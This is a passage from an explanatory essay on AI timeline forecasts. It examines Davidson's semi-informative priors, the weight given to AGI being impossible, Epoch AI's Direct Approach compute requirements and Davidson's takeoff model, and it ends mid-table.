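Cotra's 10% depends on a long series of estimates about brains, evolution and training. Her colleague Tom Davidson tried to forecast AGI using as few such estimates as possible. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which Open Philanthropy published in March 2021, he works out what someone should believe about AGI if they had been isolated since 1956, the year AI research began. The person's only information is an annual note giving the number of AI researchers, the amount of compute they use and whether AGI exists.

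In his 2021 report, Davidson defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than the human would cost. His central estimate is an 8% chance that AGI arrives by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Both figures include a 10% starting probability that AGI is impossible.

### Counting failures

Davidson treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. In the simplest version, each trial is one calendar year. Laplace's rule is standard for such cases. If every chance between 0 and 1 seems equally likely at the start, the chance of success in the next trial after n failures is 1 / (n + 2). After the 64 failed years from 1956 to 2020, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 is 20%.

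Davidson thinks this is far too high, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects rarely succeed that fast. He therefore replaces the 50% with a lower first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first trial as someone would have judged it beforehand. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, the chance in the next trial after n failures is

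1 / (N + n).

With N = 300, the annual chance of AGI falls from 1 in 300 in 1956 to 1 in 364 in 2020, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%.

To choose N, Davidson compares AGI with other goals. He lists eleven major scientific and technological advances, which took a median of 75 years. After adjusting for the list containing only successes, he gets a cautious estimate of 1 in 300. Notable mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year. The rarity of technologies that transform work and society suggests a chance below 1 in 130. He settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 and calls all these arguments fairly weak.

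Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the model with diagrams. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that no clear-cut first trial exists, let alone one with a sensible probability. The starting date matters little. With N = 300, counting from 2000 gives 4.8% by 2036, and counting from 1945 gives 4.1%. The objection about the probability is more serious, because the forecast is nearly proportional to the first-trial probability when that probability is small.

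The trial model is also a distribution over the amount of input that AGI requires. The chance that n trials all fail is

S = (N − 1) / (N − 1 + n).

With N = 300, half of the probability lies beyond 299 years of research, 20% beyond 1,200 years and 3% beyond 10,000.

### Trials measured in compute

If each trial is a calendar year, a year counts the same however many people work on AI. Davidson's second version defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. He estimates that the field has grown by about 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole, so trials come about two and a half times as fast as they would at the national rate. The forecast for 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

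In the compute version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. Each order of magnitude contains about 231 such trials, so going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP counts as much as going from 10^34 to 10^35. This suits a forecaster whose uncertainty about how much compute AGI requires spans many orders of magnitude.

Davidson sets the chance per trial in several ways. One converts from research effort, assuming that five doublings of compute advance AI as much as one doubling of total researcher-years. Another gives AGI a 50% chance by the time a training run reaches 10^24 FLOP, his estimate of a brain's computation over thirty years. A third gives it a 50% chance by 10^41 FLOP, Cotra's estimate for evolution. This method starts counting at 10^21 FLOP, about two weeks of brain computation, because developers would need to run a brain-sized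 system at least that long to debug it. He also considers a distribution that spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP and leaves 20% for higher requirements.

| Basis for the chance per trial | AGI by 2036 if the largest run costs $100 million | AGI by 2036 if it costs $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion from research effort | 7% | 13% |
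| Lifetime of one brain | 9% | 16% |
| Evolution | 13% | 22% |
| Even spread, 10^21 to 10^41 FLOP | 15% | 29% |

The average is 15%, almost four times the calendar-year figure, because Davidson expected compute to grow quickly. Compute has grown faster than in his cautious case. With the hundredfold fall in prices he assumed, $100 million would buy a run of about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2036. Grok 4 came close to that in 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has since passed it, so developers have already completed all the trials that the cautious case allowed until 2036.

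### The weight on impossibility

All these versions imply that AGI arrives eventually if its inputs keep growing without limit. Davidson therefore adds the hypothesis that AGI is impossible, under which every trial fails. He combines it with the other models using a hyperprior, a set of starting weights that he then updates on the fact that AGI has not yet been developed. His central estimate starts with 30% on each of the models based on calendar years, researcher-years and compute, and 10% on impossibility. His low estimate starts with 20% on impossibility. He set these starting weights by intuition.

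Let q be the starting weight on impossibility, and S the probability that AGI would still be absent if it is possible. The updated weight is

q' = q / (q + (1 − q) × S).

The failure to build AGI so far raises the probability that it is impossible, unless S, the chance of having no AGI by now if it is possible, is 100%. If q, the starting probability that AGI is impossible, is 10% and S is 50%, the updated probability is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.45), or about 18%. Out of 100 imagined worlds, AGI is impossible in 10 and possible in 90. Half of the 90 have it by now, which leaves 55 worlds without it, including the 10 where it is impossible.

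Davidson uses an imaginary button to show that a forecaster contradicts himself if he doesn't update his weights after each failure. Suppose someone is 50% sure that the button can never make a sound, and otherwise thinks that each press has a 50% chance of making one. If he never changes these weights, he gives every press a 25% chance. Over three presses, that implies a 58% chance of at least one sound, which contradicts his 50% confidence that no press will ever make one.

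The next table applies the rule to calendar-year trials with a starting weight of 20%. The figures for 2036 are Davidson's, and those for 2100 come from extending his formula.

| First-trial probability | S in 2020 | Weight on impossibility in 2020 | AGI by 2036, without and with the hypothesis | AGI by 2100, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 94% | 21% | 1.5%, 1.2% | 7%, 6% |
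| 1/300 | 82% | 23% | 4.2%, 3.2% | 18%, 14% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 29% | 8.9%, 6.3% | 33%, 23% |
| 1/50 | 43% | 37% | 12%, 7.9% | 41%, 26% |
| 1/10 | 12% | 67% | 18%, 5.9% | 52%, 17% |

Sixty-four years without AGI should most change the views of people who expected it to be easy. Someone who started with a chance of 1 in 10 a year should now think AGI is probably impossible, and should give it a lower chance by 2036 than someone who started with 1 in 50. Davidson finds updates this large implausible and treats them as a reason to prefer starting chances (first-trial probabilities) below 1 in 20. A sceptic who started at 1 in 1,000 has learned almost nothing from the 64 years, so her low forecast comes almost entirely from her starting chance.

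According to a footnote in the Open Philanthropy report, the table may overstate the effect, because someone who adds the hypothesis might also raise the first-trial probability to keep the same overall chance of success within the first century. With N = 300, that chance is 25%. Keeping it at 25% with a 20% probability of impossibility requires lowering N to about 221. The forecast for 2036 is then 4.0%, compared with 4.2% without the hypothesis. The effect on near-term forecasts therefore depends on whether the forecaster's original estimate already allowed for impossibility.

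With Davidson's central weights, the rule gives an S of about 72%, which raises the probability that AGI is impossible from 10% to about 13% by 2020. If the hypothesis that AGI is impossible were removed, the forecast for AGI by 2036 would rise from 7.5% to about 8.7%, and the forecast for 2100 from 20% to about 23%. Only 13 points of the 80% chance of no AGI by 2100 come from impossibility, and the other 67 come from worlds where AGI is possible but takes longer.

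### Each order of magnitude without AGI

When progress is measured in compute, the same rule raises the probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI each time developers pass another order of magnitude without success. The size of the increase depends on how the forecaster spreads probability over the possible finite compute requirements. Cotra used similar reasoning when she lowered the probability that compute levels developers had already tried would be enough.

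With the version based on evolution, the chance that AGI is still absent k orders of magnitude above 10^21 FLOP, if it is possible, is 20 / (20 + k). The table starts impossibility at 10% and compares this long-tailed distribution with one that spreads the other 90% evenly between 10^21 and 10^41 FLOP. (Davidson's even spread left 20% above 10^41. Using 10% lets both columns start from the same place.)

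| Largest run without AGI | Never probability, long tail | Never probability, even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 11% | 11% |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4) | 12% | 13% |
| 10^30 FLOP | 14% | 17% |
| 10^35 FLOP | 16% | 27% |
| 10^41 FLOP | 18% | 100% |

Training runs so far have barely changed the figures in either column. Counting better algorithms would put Grok 4 at about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, but that raises the long-tail figure only from 12.5% to 13.5%.

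The columns diverge at computing requirements that nobody can test for decades. The even spread has an end-point, so each failure rules out a fixed part of the range until nothing is left. The long-tailed prior still puts plenty of probability on 10^50 or 10^80 after a failure at 10^35, so the probability that AGI is impossible rises much less than it otherwise would. Davidson recommends the even spread to anyone confident that a training run with as much computation as evolution would succeed, because his trial model cannot represent that belief without putting most of its probability close to the starting point.

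These increases occur only if AGI does not arrive. As of 2020, the chance that AGI arrives and the never probability drops to zero balances them, so the never probability is not expected to rise.

### Partial progress

The person in isolation learns only whether AGI exists, so a year in which AI systems learned to do half of a lawyer's work would count as a failure, the same as a year in which they learned nothing. Davidson excluded evidence of partial progress, along with expert surveys and estimates of how far along the field is, because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust.

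Davidson expected the adjustment to be downward for the next few years, since the systems of 2021 were a long way from AGI. Ruling out AGI by 2025 lowers his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. AGI did not arrive by 2025, so the model now gives 4.6% to someone who knows nothing else about AI.

Partial progress can cancel the whole rise in the never probability that comes from not having reached AGI yet. In the worked example, that failure raised the probability that AGI is impossible from 10% to 18%, assuming a 50% chance of success by now if AGI is possible. Suppose the abilities that AI systems gained along the way were twice as likely if AGI is possible as if it is not. The odds on impossibility then halve, and its probability returns to 10%. Stronger evidence would take it below 10%. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, for example,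 Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) see no fundamental blockers that would stop the current paradigm, broadly interpreted, at human level. Anyone who accepts that judgement has little reason to raise q because years have passed without AGI.

Knowing how many abilities are still missing can also lower a forecast. Davidson considers a model in which AGI requires several independent abilities, and Laplace's rule gives each a 50% chance of being achieved in the first year. If researchers have tried for 64 years and one ability is still missing, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. If three are missing, it is 0.8%, rising to 22% by 2120. Davidson uses the model without specifying how many abilities are missing.

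### Whether impossibility needs its own hypothesis

A distribution with a long enough tail already gives some probability to AGI arriving extremely late, which is close to never. In the researcher-year version, Davidson assumes that the number of AI researchers grows until 2100 and then stays constant, after which each further 1% increase in total effort takes longer than the last. If the number grows by 4.3% a year until 2100, there is a 41% chance that AGI is still absent after 1.2 million years of research. With growth of 12.9%, the chance is 28%. Adding a 10% starting probability that AGI is impossible changes little in a forecast that stops at 2100.

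The separate hypothesis that AGI is impossible matters more if inputs grow far beyond expectations, or if a forecaster uses compute trials with a short tail and must assign the remaining probability to something once the finite possibilities run out.

Davidson's 10% covers the possibility that AGI is extremely hard as well as the possibility that it is impossible. In a footnote, he considers the view that AGI requires so many independent achievements that a century of effort has almost no chance of producing it. He thinks nobody should be confident of this view, but he allows for it by giving more weight to impossibility. A forecast with a long tail already covers extreme difficulty, so someone who uses the 10% together with a very low first-trial probability counts the same doubt twice.

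The economist Robin Hanson began his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), a review of a draft, by contrasting papers that state their key assumptions at the start with papers that scatter them. Davidson's weight on AGI being impossible is a fair example of an assumption that readers have to dig for.

Another academic reviewer was uncomfortable with using a single probability for this kind of uncertainty. Someone would give heads a 50% chance both for a coin they know is fair and for a coin they know nothing about, but they should hold the first belief more firmly. A 10% based on intuition likewise doesn't show how firmly to hold it. One remedy is to run the calculation with a range of values. With Davidson's other central inputs, raising the starting probability that AGI is impossible from 0% to 20% lowers the forecast for AGI by 2100 from 23% to 17%. The forecast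 changes little because the trial models already put most of the probability after 2100.

Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, who reviewed the report together, objected that AI research is not a series of identical independent trials, since each stage builds on earlier ones. Davidson replies that models in which AGI requires many stages give lower probabilities in the early decades but come within a factor of two of his results after about fifty years. This agreement depends partly on his choice to give each model the same overall chance of success in the first century.

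Reviewers also suggested other comparisons, including ancient ambitions: immortality, teleportation, mind control, soothsaying, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Only the moon flight has succeeded, so a forecaster who took this list as the best guide would start with a probability of impossibility far above 10%. Davidson gives the list little weight because most experts consider AGI feasible in principle and the human brain shows that a generally intelligent system can exist. Alchemists had no comparable example of lead being turned into gold cheaply. The brain is strong evidence that AGI is physically possible, but weaker evidence that AGI is possible under Davidson's definition, which also requires a program to cost no more than a person.

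"Impossible" here means impossible by any method, whereas Cotra's 10% covers only the methods of 2020. The probability that current methods never reach AGI must be at least as large as the probability that no method does. A reader who accepts Davidson's 13% for 2020 therefore cannot also give 10% to the failure of current methods, unless the two estimates have different targets. The targets do differ slightly, because many narrow systems could transform the world before any one program matches people at every cognitive task.

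## Epoch AI's Direct Approach: 9% of simulations with no arrival by 2100

Cotra and Davidson each picked a probability for the case where no amount of compute is enough. The Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI published in February 2023, does not include such a probability. It calculates the compute requirement from the measured errors of language models, and the result is finite for any target a forecaster chooses. Epoch AI's forecast based on this method gives a 9% chance of no transformative AI by 2100, all of it from simulations in which the requirement is finite but developers never reach it.

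### From prediction error to a compute requirement

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a great deal of text. The less probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the larger its error. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, start from a scaling law, a formula that links this error to the size of the model and the amount of training text. A DeepMind team fitted it to about 400 models in 2022 and then built a model called Chinchilla to match:

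L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

L is the average error per token, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Human writing is not fully predictable, so even a perfect predictor would make the error E. The last two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Their sum, the remaining error, measures how far the model's text still differs statistically from the human text it learned from.

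Suppose a judge reads a text one token at a time without knowing whether a person or the model wrote it. Each token gives a little evidence, and the average amount per token equals the remaining error. A judge who starts at even odds and wants to be 90% sure needs, on average, about

k = 1.76 × s / remaining error

tokens, where 1.76 is the evidence that 90% confidence takes. The s is the slowdown of the judge. An ideal judge, who knows exactly how likely the person and the model each were to write every token, has an s of 1. Real people overlook most of the evidence and need s times as many tokens.

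Barnett and Besiroglu illustrate k with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's, the program is hard to detect in a single game, because most games end sooner. Since they assume that "indistinguishability implies competence", they infer that the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

A forecaster then has to choose how long a text the model must get past the judge, and how slow the judge is. With Epoch AI's central values for the constants, and the best split of compute between model size and data, the remaining error falls with the 0.154 power of compute. Ten times the compute cuts the error by about 30%, and cutting the error tenfold takes about 3 million times the compute, or 6.5 orders of magnitude. Either a text ten times as long or a judge ten times as fast therefore raises the compute required by 6.5 orders of magnitude.

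The table applies the formula to three lengths. The slowdowns are roughly the 15th percentile, median and 85th percentile of Epoch AI's estimate.

| Text that must pass the judge | Slowdown 10 | Slowdown 53 | Slowdown 290 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 tokens (an average scientific paper) | 5 × 10^35 FLOP | 10^31 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 21,000 tokens (Epoch AI's median) | 3 × 10^39 FLOP | 5 × 10^34 FLOP | 8 × 10^29 FLOP |
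| 222,000 tokens (Epoch AI's 90th percentile) | 10^46 FLOP | 2 × 10^41 FLOP | 4 × 10^36 FLOP |

The requirement varies by twenty orders of magnitude across the table, about as widely as in Cotra's report. Epoch AI took both ranges from a poll of its staff. It chose scientific papers as the standard because an AI that could write them as well as scientists do would probably transform the economy by automating research. It calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective input.

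The dates are just as sensitive. The research group Convergence Analysis varied the inputs of the published model, whose median was then 2033. Making the text ten times as long moved the median to 2057. Assuming judges are only two to five times slower than ideal moved it to 2076.

Both inputs could be measured. Barnett and Besiroglu propose showing volunteers a text word by word, paying them to say quickly and accurately whether a machine wrote it, and comparing their speed with the ideal judge's. For length, they suggest applying the method to chess and Go and checking its predictions against the compute those games actually took.

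### Why the result is a soft upper bound

If the premise holds, a model that nobody can tell from an expert must be at least as good as the expert. But a model can be competent without imitating people. A program can play brilliant Go in a style no person would use, for example, so developers may find a method that needs less compute. The upper bound on compute is soft because it depends on uncertain inputs and on a scaling law that may not hold at much larger sizes.

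Epoch AI wanted an estimate rather than a bound, so it shifted the whole distribution of compute requirements down. It multiplied each requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, by five sevenths. A requirement of 5 × 10^34 FLOP became about 10^32, and 10^46 became 10^40. It also lowered the probability of requirements near the amounts of compute developers had already tried, much as Cotra did.

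The choice of five sevenths is a judgement, and the adjustment lowers the largest requirements most. It takes about three orders of magnitude off the middle of the distribution and six off a requirement of 10^46. The largest requirements are the most likely to stay out of reach all century, so a correction meant for the centre of the forecast also removes much of the probability of no arrival.

### Where the last 9% comes from

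Epoch AI's interactive model runs many simulations. Each one draws a requirement, a path for spending on the largest training run, a path for the price of computation and a path for algorithmic progress. Transformative AI arrives in the first year when effective compute exceeds the requirement. The results are:

- 57% by 2030
- 85% by 2050
- 91% by 2100

The median arrival date is 2029, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are 2025 and 2084. Epoch AI presents these dates as the output of an extrapolation, not as its authors' considered view.

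The formula always gives a finite compute requirement, because the remaining error approaches zero as compute grows. A large enough model can therefore pass any judge for any finite length of text. In the notation used earlier, q is zero and the ceiling is 100%, but limits on growth keep the forecast below that.

The limit on algorithmic progress has a median of about 5.2 orders of magnitude, a 160,000-fold gain over 2022 algorithms. The limit on spending has a median of 0.14% of world product, or about $165 billion at the model's 2023 figure. Chips can gain at most 250-fold from specialising in AI work, on top of ordinary improvement.

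The next table shows how much effective compute these limits allow in 2100. It assumes that world product grows by 2.6% a year, that chips improve by the full 250-fold, and that a dollar bought 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2023. It leaves out ordinary improvement in chips, which would raise the figure in every row.

| Where both limits fall | Algorithmic gain | Largest budget in 2100 | Effective compute in 2100 |
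|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 180-fold | $110 billion | 2 × 10^33 FLOP |
| Median | 160,000-fold | $1.2 trillion | 2 × 10^37 FLOP |
| 90th percentile | a trillionfold | $12 trillion | 10^45 FLOP |

A simulation can end without transformative AI because it drew a very large compute requirement. It can also draw an ordinary requirement of 10^34 FLOP and never reach it because both limits came out low. This second case is rarer, because both limits fall at or below their 10th percentiles in only 1% of simulations.

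The limits also explain why the forecast gains 28 points between 2030 and 2050 but only six between 2050 and 2100. In a typical simulation, spending reaches its limit in the early 2030s, algorithms in the early 2040s and chip specialisation in the mid-2040s. After that, budgets grow only as fast as the world economy, which adds about half an order of magnitude between 2050 and 2100, so a simulation that has not reached transformative AI by 2050 rarely does so later.

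Epoch AI warns that models of this kind can overstate the chance of very long waits. The simulations hold the growth trends fixed, so in them an AI system that could do half of a chip designer's work would not speed up the arrival of better chips.

Readers who doubt that scaling works at all can add their own q, the probability that it never does. Setting q to 10% lowers the three figures to 51%, 77% and 82%. The median moves only to about 2030, because the curve is steep there, but there is no longer a date by which the probability reaches 90%.

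### The curve that had to reach 100%

Until 9 January 2024, the model's charts showed only a curve rescaled on the assumption that transformative AI arrives by 2100, which excluded the 9% of simulations with no arrival by then. Epoch AI removed the rescaling on that date.

Rescaling the current results means dividing them by 0.91. This raises the probability of transformative AI from 57% to 63% by 2030, from 85% to 93% by 2050, and from 91% to 100% by 2100. The median moves by less than half a year, but the 90% date moves from 2084 to before 2050. A reader of the old chart would therefore have put the 90% date at least 34 years too early.

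The error does not seem to have affected the printed probabilities. Hadshar ran the model in 2023 for *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, mainly to try out inputs from a forecasting tournament. With Epoch AI's own inputs, the model gave 70% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. A rescaled figure for 2100 would have been 100%.

That 80% leaves 20% for no arrival, compared with 9% in the current model. Convergence Analysis still reported 79% by 2100 in May 2024. Removing the rescaling only lowers figures, so it cannot explain the rise to 91%. Faster growth in spending cannot explain it either, because budgets reach their limit long before 2100 at both the old and the new rate. A lower distribution of requirements is the likelier cause, though Epoch AI's list of changes does not attribute the rise to any single change. The probability of no arrival halved between versions of the same method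 without anyone having found evidence about whether scaling works.

### How the 2023 settings have fared

The model gave a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2025, and that date has passed. If nobody builds it by the end of 2026, about a fifth of the simulations will have predicted arrival too early, based on linear interpolation between the model's 10% and 50% dates. Discarding those simulations would lower the probability of arrival by 2030 from 57% to 46% and raise the probability of no arrival by 2100 from 9% to about 11%.

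The model's spending assumption has held up well. Epoch AI starts from a $61 million training run in 2023 and assumes the cost grows 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year. At the middle of that range and 2023 compute prices, the largest run would use about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 and 6 × 10^26 in 2026. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 in 2025, and the figure reported in the press for GPT-6 Astra is nearly 10^27. Cheaper chips explain part of the difference. Until October 2023 the model assumed growth of only 34% to 91% a year, which implies about 10^26 FLOP in 2026, a tenth of the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

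Algorithms have probably improved faster than the model assumed. Its baseline of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year comes from image recognition, and the published specification cuts this by about a third for the kind of model that might become transformative. The result is a gain of about 1.8-fold a year, while recent estimates are about threefold.

Threefold gains since 2023 would make GPT-6 Astra's training worth about 3 × 10^28 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. The median requirement, after Epoch AI's downward adjustment, is about 10^32, which is 3.6 orders of magnitude higher. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year and algorithms improved threefold, developers would reach that requirement in about three years, close to the model's median of 2029. The inputs have so far kept pace with the forecast, but growth in compute cannot show whether 10^32 is the right target.

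### Barnett's own forecast

Barnett gave a more cautious forecast in May 2023, in Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*. He defines the arrival of transformative AI as the first year when world product or energy use exceeds its previous peak by 30%, or when fewer than a billion people remain alive.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive model | 57% | 85% | 91% |
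| Interactive model with a 10% never probability | 51% | 77% | 82% |
| Barnett's personal forecast | 18% | 54% | 78% |

He centred his estimate of the requirement on 10^32 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. This was not a cautious estimate, as its centre was eight orders of magnitude below the 10^40 FLOP he had described as a reasonable hard upper bound when he introduced the Direct Approach.

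If the estimate is a bell curve over orders of magnitude, 10^40 FLOP is eight orders of magnitude, or 2.7 standard deviations, above the centre, and 0.4% of the probability lies beyond it. Cotra put at least 15% above 10^41 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is equivalent to about 4 × 10^39 FLOP with 2023 algorithms. Barnett's curve has 0.6% above that level.

The possibility that the requirement is too large for any developer to meet therefore explains very little of his 22% chance of no transformative AI by 2100. Even if effective compute stopped growing at 2 × 10^37 FLOP, the median limit in the interactive model, only about 4% of his curve would lie above that limit. The other 18 points or so must come from delay and from doubt about the model itself.

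Barnett expected substantial regulation, and he also allowed for war, economic depression and disasters. He was wary of early dates because robotics was progressing slowly and most labour has a physical part. He thought transformative AI would probably arrive within 15 years if there were no large delays. Taking everything into account, his median was 2045.

Barnett did not say how to divide the 18 points. If regulation accounts for all of them, he had almost no doubt that scaling current methods would work. If doubt about the model accounts for half, his probability that scaling never gets there was near 10%, the same as Cotra's. He and Cotra both put the probability of transformative AI by 2100 at 78%, but her remaining 22% lies inside the compute model and most of his lies outside it. Barnett later said that an argument by Besiroglu and Ege Erdil had made him slightly more sceptical that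 transformative AI would arrive this century.

### Does indistinguishable text imply competence?

Much of the doubt about the model concerns its premise. *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (Henshall, 2024) relates the objection that imitating an ability is different from having it. Russell Crowe played the mathematician John Nash in a film, but a better performance would not have made him a better mathematician. Researchers at Epoch AI reply that language models acquire the ability to reason as they grow, so they do more than superficially imitate human behaviour. Other researchers think it is unclear whether current models reason at all.

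The objection is weak if the judge is capable. A mathematician would have exposed Crowe in minutes by asking him to prove something new, and Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge any tools and unlimited time. Such a judge can use any lack of competence that shows in the text as evidence that it is an imitation.

However, the forecast does not use a strong judge. Against an ideal judge, a model would need about 10^46 FLOP to pass as human for 21,000 tokens. Assuming a judge 53 times slower lowers that to 5 × 10^34 FLOP, a cut of eleven orders of magnitude. Some of the cut is fair, because an ideal judge would also notice harmless habits, such as slightly favoring one synonym over another. But a slow judge might also miss the one false step in a long proof. If people overlook errors that matter, a model could pass the test without being able to do the work, and the result would no longer be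 an upper bound.

A judge who only reads scientific papers also cannot tell real laboratory results from invented ones, so passing the test shows that a model can write up research. Doing research also takes experiments, and scaling laws for text don't predict how much compute a model needs to learn from them. Barnett acknowledged that his method addressed reliable reasoning over long stretches and that science requires more than good reasoning.

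The bound would also fail if the scaling law stopped holding. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* notes that the law seems inaccurate for present models, since it implies that an ideal judge could identify them within a few tokens. Epoch AI accepts that the error for much larger models will tend to be high, but points out that similar laws have held over many orders of magnitude and for many kinds of data.

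Suppose some error, say 0.01 per token, remains however large the model becomes. A judge with a slowdown of 53 would then identify the model after about 9,300 tokens, and no amount of compute would get it to 21,000. Under the Chinchilla formula, a model trained with 3 × 10^28 FLOP still has a remaining error of about 0.04, so measurements of today's models could easily miss a floor at 0.01. Barnett himself thought that a real model might never reach the true unpredictability of English, because it can take in only a limited stretch of earlier text. The Direct Approach gives zero probability that scaling never reaches transformative AI because of the formula it uses, and the data behind that formula cannot confirm the zero.

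Data could also run out. Under the formula, 5 × 10^34 FLOP requires about 5 × 10^18 training tokens, more than three million times what Chinchilla used. Epoch AI argued in 2023 that data needs grow only about half as fast as compute, that low-quality internet text would last until at least 2030, and that models could generate more. Barnett suggested adding two orders of magnitude to the requirement because scientific text may be harder to learn than internet text. But more compute would not help if no source of text were large enough.

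One correction has instead moved the forecast arrival of transformative AI earlier. In 2024 an Epoch AI team that included Besiroglu tried to reproduce the Chinchilla law and found that the published version fits DeepMind's own data badly. Under the published law, the optimal ratio for a model of Chinchilla's size is about 70 training tokens per parameter, but DeepMind used about 20. Convergence Analysis found the earlier arrival by putting the corrected constants into another version of the model that Epoch AI had released.

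The strongest reason to think the bound is loose is what models can already do. For GPT-6 Astra's effective compute, the formula predicts that a judge with a slowdown of 53 would spot the model within about 2,300 tokens, less than half of an average paper. Yet public models can do much of the day-long skilled work in METR's tests. Models are much better at skilled work than at imitating people, probably in part because developers now also train them by rewarding correct answers, which does not require them to sound like a person. This makes a requirement below the bound more likely. It also weakens the case for a floor, since a permanent error in predicting text need not stop a model from learning to solve problems.

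### Slower dates from the model's own authors

Besiroglu told Henshall in January 2024 that researchers at Epoch AI, which built the model, tended to expect slower progress than it predicts. In *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (April 2025), Erdil and Besiroglu put their own timelines at 2045 or later, at least 16 years after the interactive model's median.

The never probability, q, would have to be strikingly large to explain that gap on its own. The model gives about 78% by 2045 if its curve rises in a straight line between 2030 and 2050, and probably a little more, since the curve flattens. Lowering that to 50% takes a q of at least 36%, more than three times Cotra's. Erdil and Besiroglu instead stress the other innovations that AI needs before it can change the economy, the difficulty of scaling up hardware, and the implausibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly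 improve themselves. All of these lengthen the wait, but none requires scaling current methods to fail.

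## Models in which AI speeds up AI research: Davidson 2023 and the AI Futures Project

Epoch AI's simulations keep spending, chips and algorithms on fixed growth paths, regardless of what AI systems can do. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, released in 2023, drops that restriction. As training runs grow, AI systems take over part of the work of designing chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and AI reaches the next threshold sooner. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of cognitive work to doing all of it.

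Davidson's median date for AGI is 2043. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he compares this with 2053 in Cotra's model and attributes the ten-year difference mainly to larger budgets and AI's help with research, since he took the compute requirements from her. In 11% of his simulations, AI still cannot do all cognitive work by 2100.

### From a fifth of the tasks to all of them

Davidson measures progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI can readily perform, weighting each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily" means that an organisation could profitably adapt its work to the AI within a year if it made this a priority. AI that could take over 20% of the tasks would add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy. Davidson defines AGI as AI that can readily perform all of them.

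Davidson's median requirement for AGI is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. In the full *Takeoff speeds report* he explains that he added one order of magnitude to Cotra's median of 10^35 because AGI is harder to build than transformative AI. He puts the requirement for AI that can do 20% of the tasks 10,000 times lower, at 10^32 FLOP, and interpolates between the two.

The evidence for a gap of 10,000 is thin, as Davidson acknowledges. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size would close the gap, which makes it about five orders of magnitude. Human brain sizes suggest about two orders of magnitude. Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would add about 120, and a model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute. The gap would exceed five orders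 of magnitude if AI could learn the easy tasks from ten-second attempts but needed month-long attempts for the rest. It would be small if handing over parts of a job were so awkward that AI wasn't useful to companies until it could nearly do the whole job. Davidson settles on four orders of magnitude and considers anything from one to eight plausible.

The next table shows how the model changes the dates for three fixed requirements. The last two columns have slightly different targets, transformative AI for Cotra's framework and AGI for Davidson's.

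| Requirement for AGI (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Gap between 20% and 100% of tasks | Cotra's framework | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 10^3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 10^4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 | 10^6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Making AGI a million times harder delays it by 19 years in Cotra's framework but by 12 in Davidson's, because in his model AI systems that fall well short of AGI help to develop it. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson writes that this raised his probability of AGI by 2060. For AGI not to arrive by then, the world would have to reach about 2040 without building AI good enough to bring it about within two decades.

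### How the research loop works

Davidson splits physical compute into FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. He estimates how fast each of these, and software efficiency, would grow if people did all the research. He assumes that investors and governments "wake up" once AI can automate about 6% of tasks. Spending then rises sharply, with research spending growing by about 17% a year for chips and 25% for algorithms. He converts spending into progress using a standard economic model in which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of cumulative spending on chip research has recently produced about 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar. Each doubling for algorithms produces about 1.25 doublings of efficiency.

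On these assumptions, effective compute grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year until the largest run uses the maximum possible share of the world's chips, and by 0.4 a year after that. Crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years in this simple calculation and about 12 in the full model, which adds some delays.

AI also adds to research output. If it performs a share x of research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the remaining 1 − x, which multiplies output by at least 1 / (1 − x). Output can rise further because AI systems can do far more of the automated work than people did. The size of this further gain depends on how much the unautomated tasks limit overall progress. Davidson's best guess is that the total multiplier is at most 1 / (1 − x)^3.

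| Share of research tasks that AI performs | Smallest speed-up | Largest speed-up |
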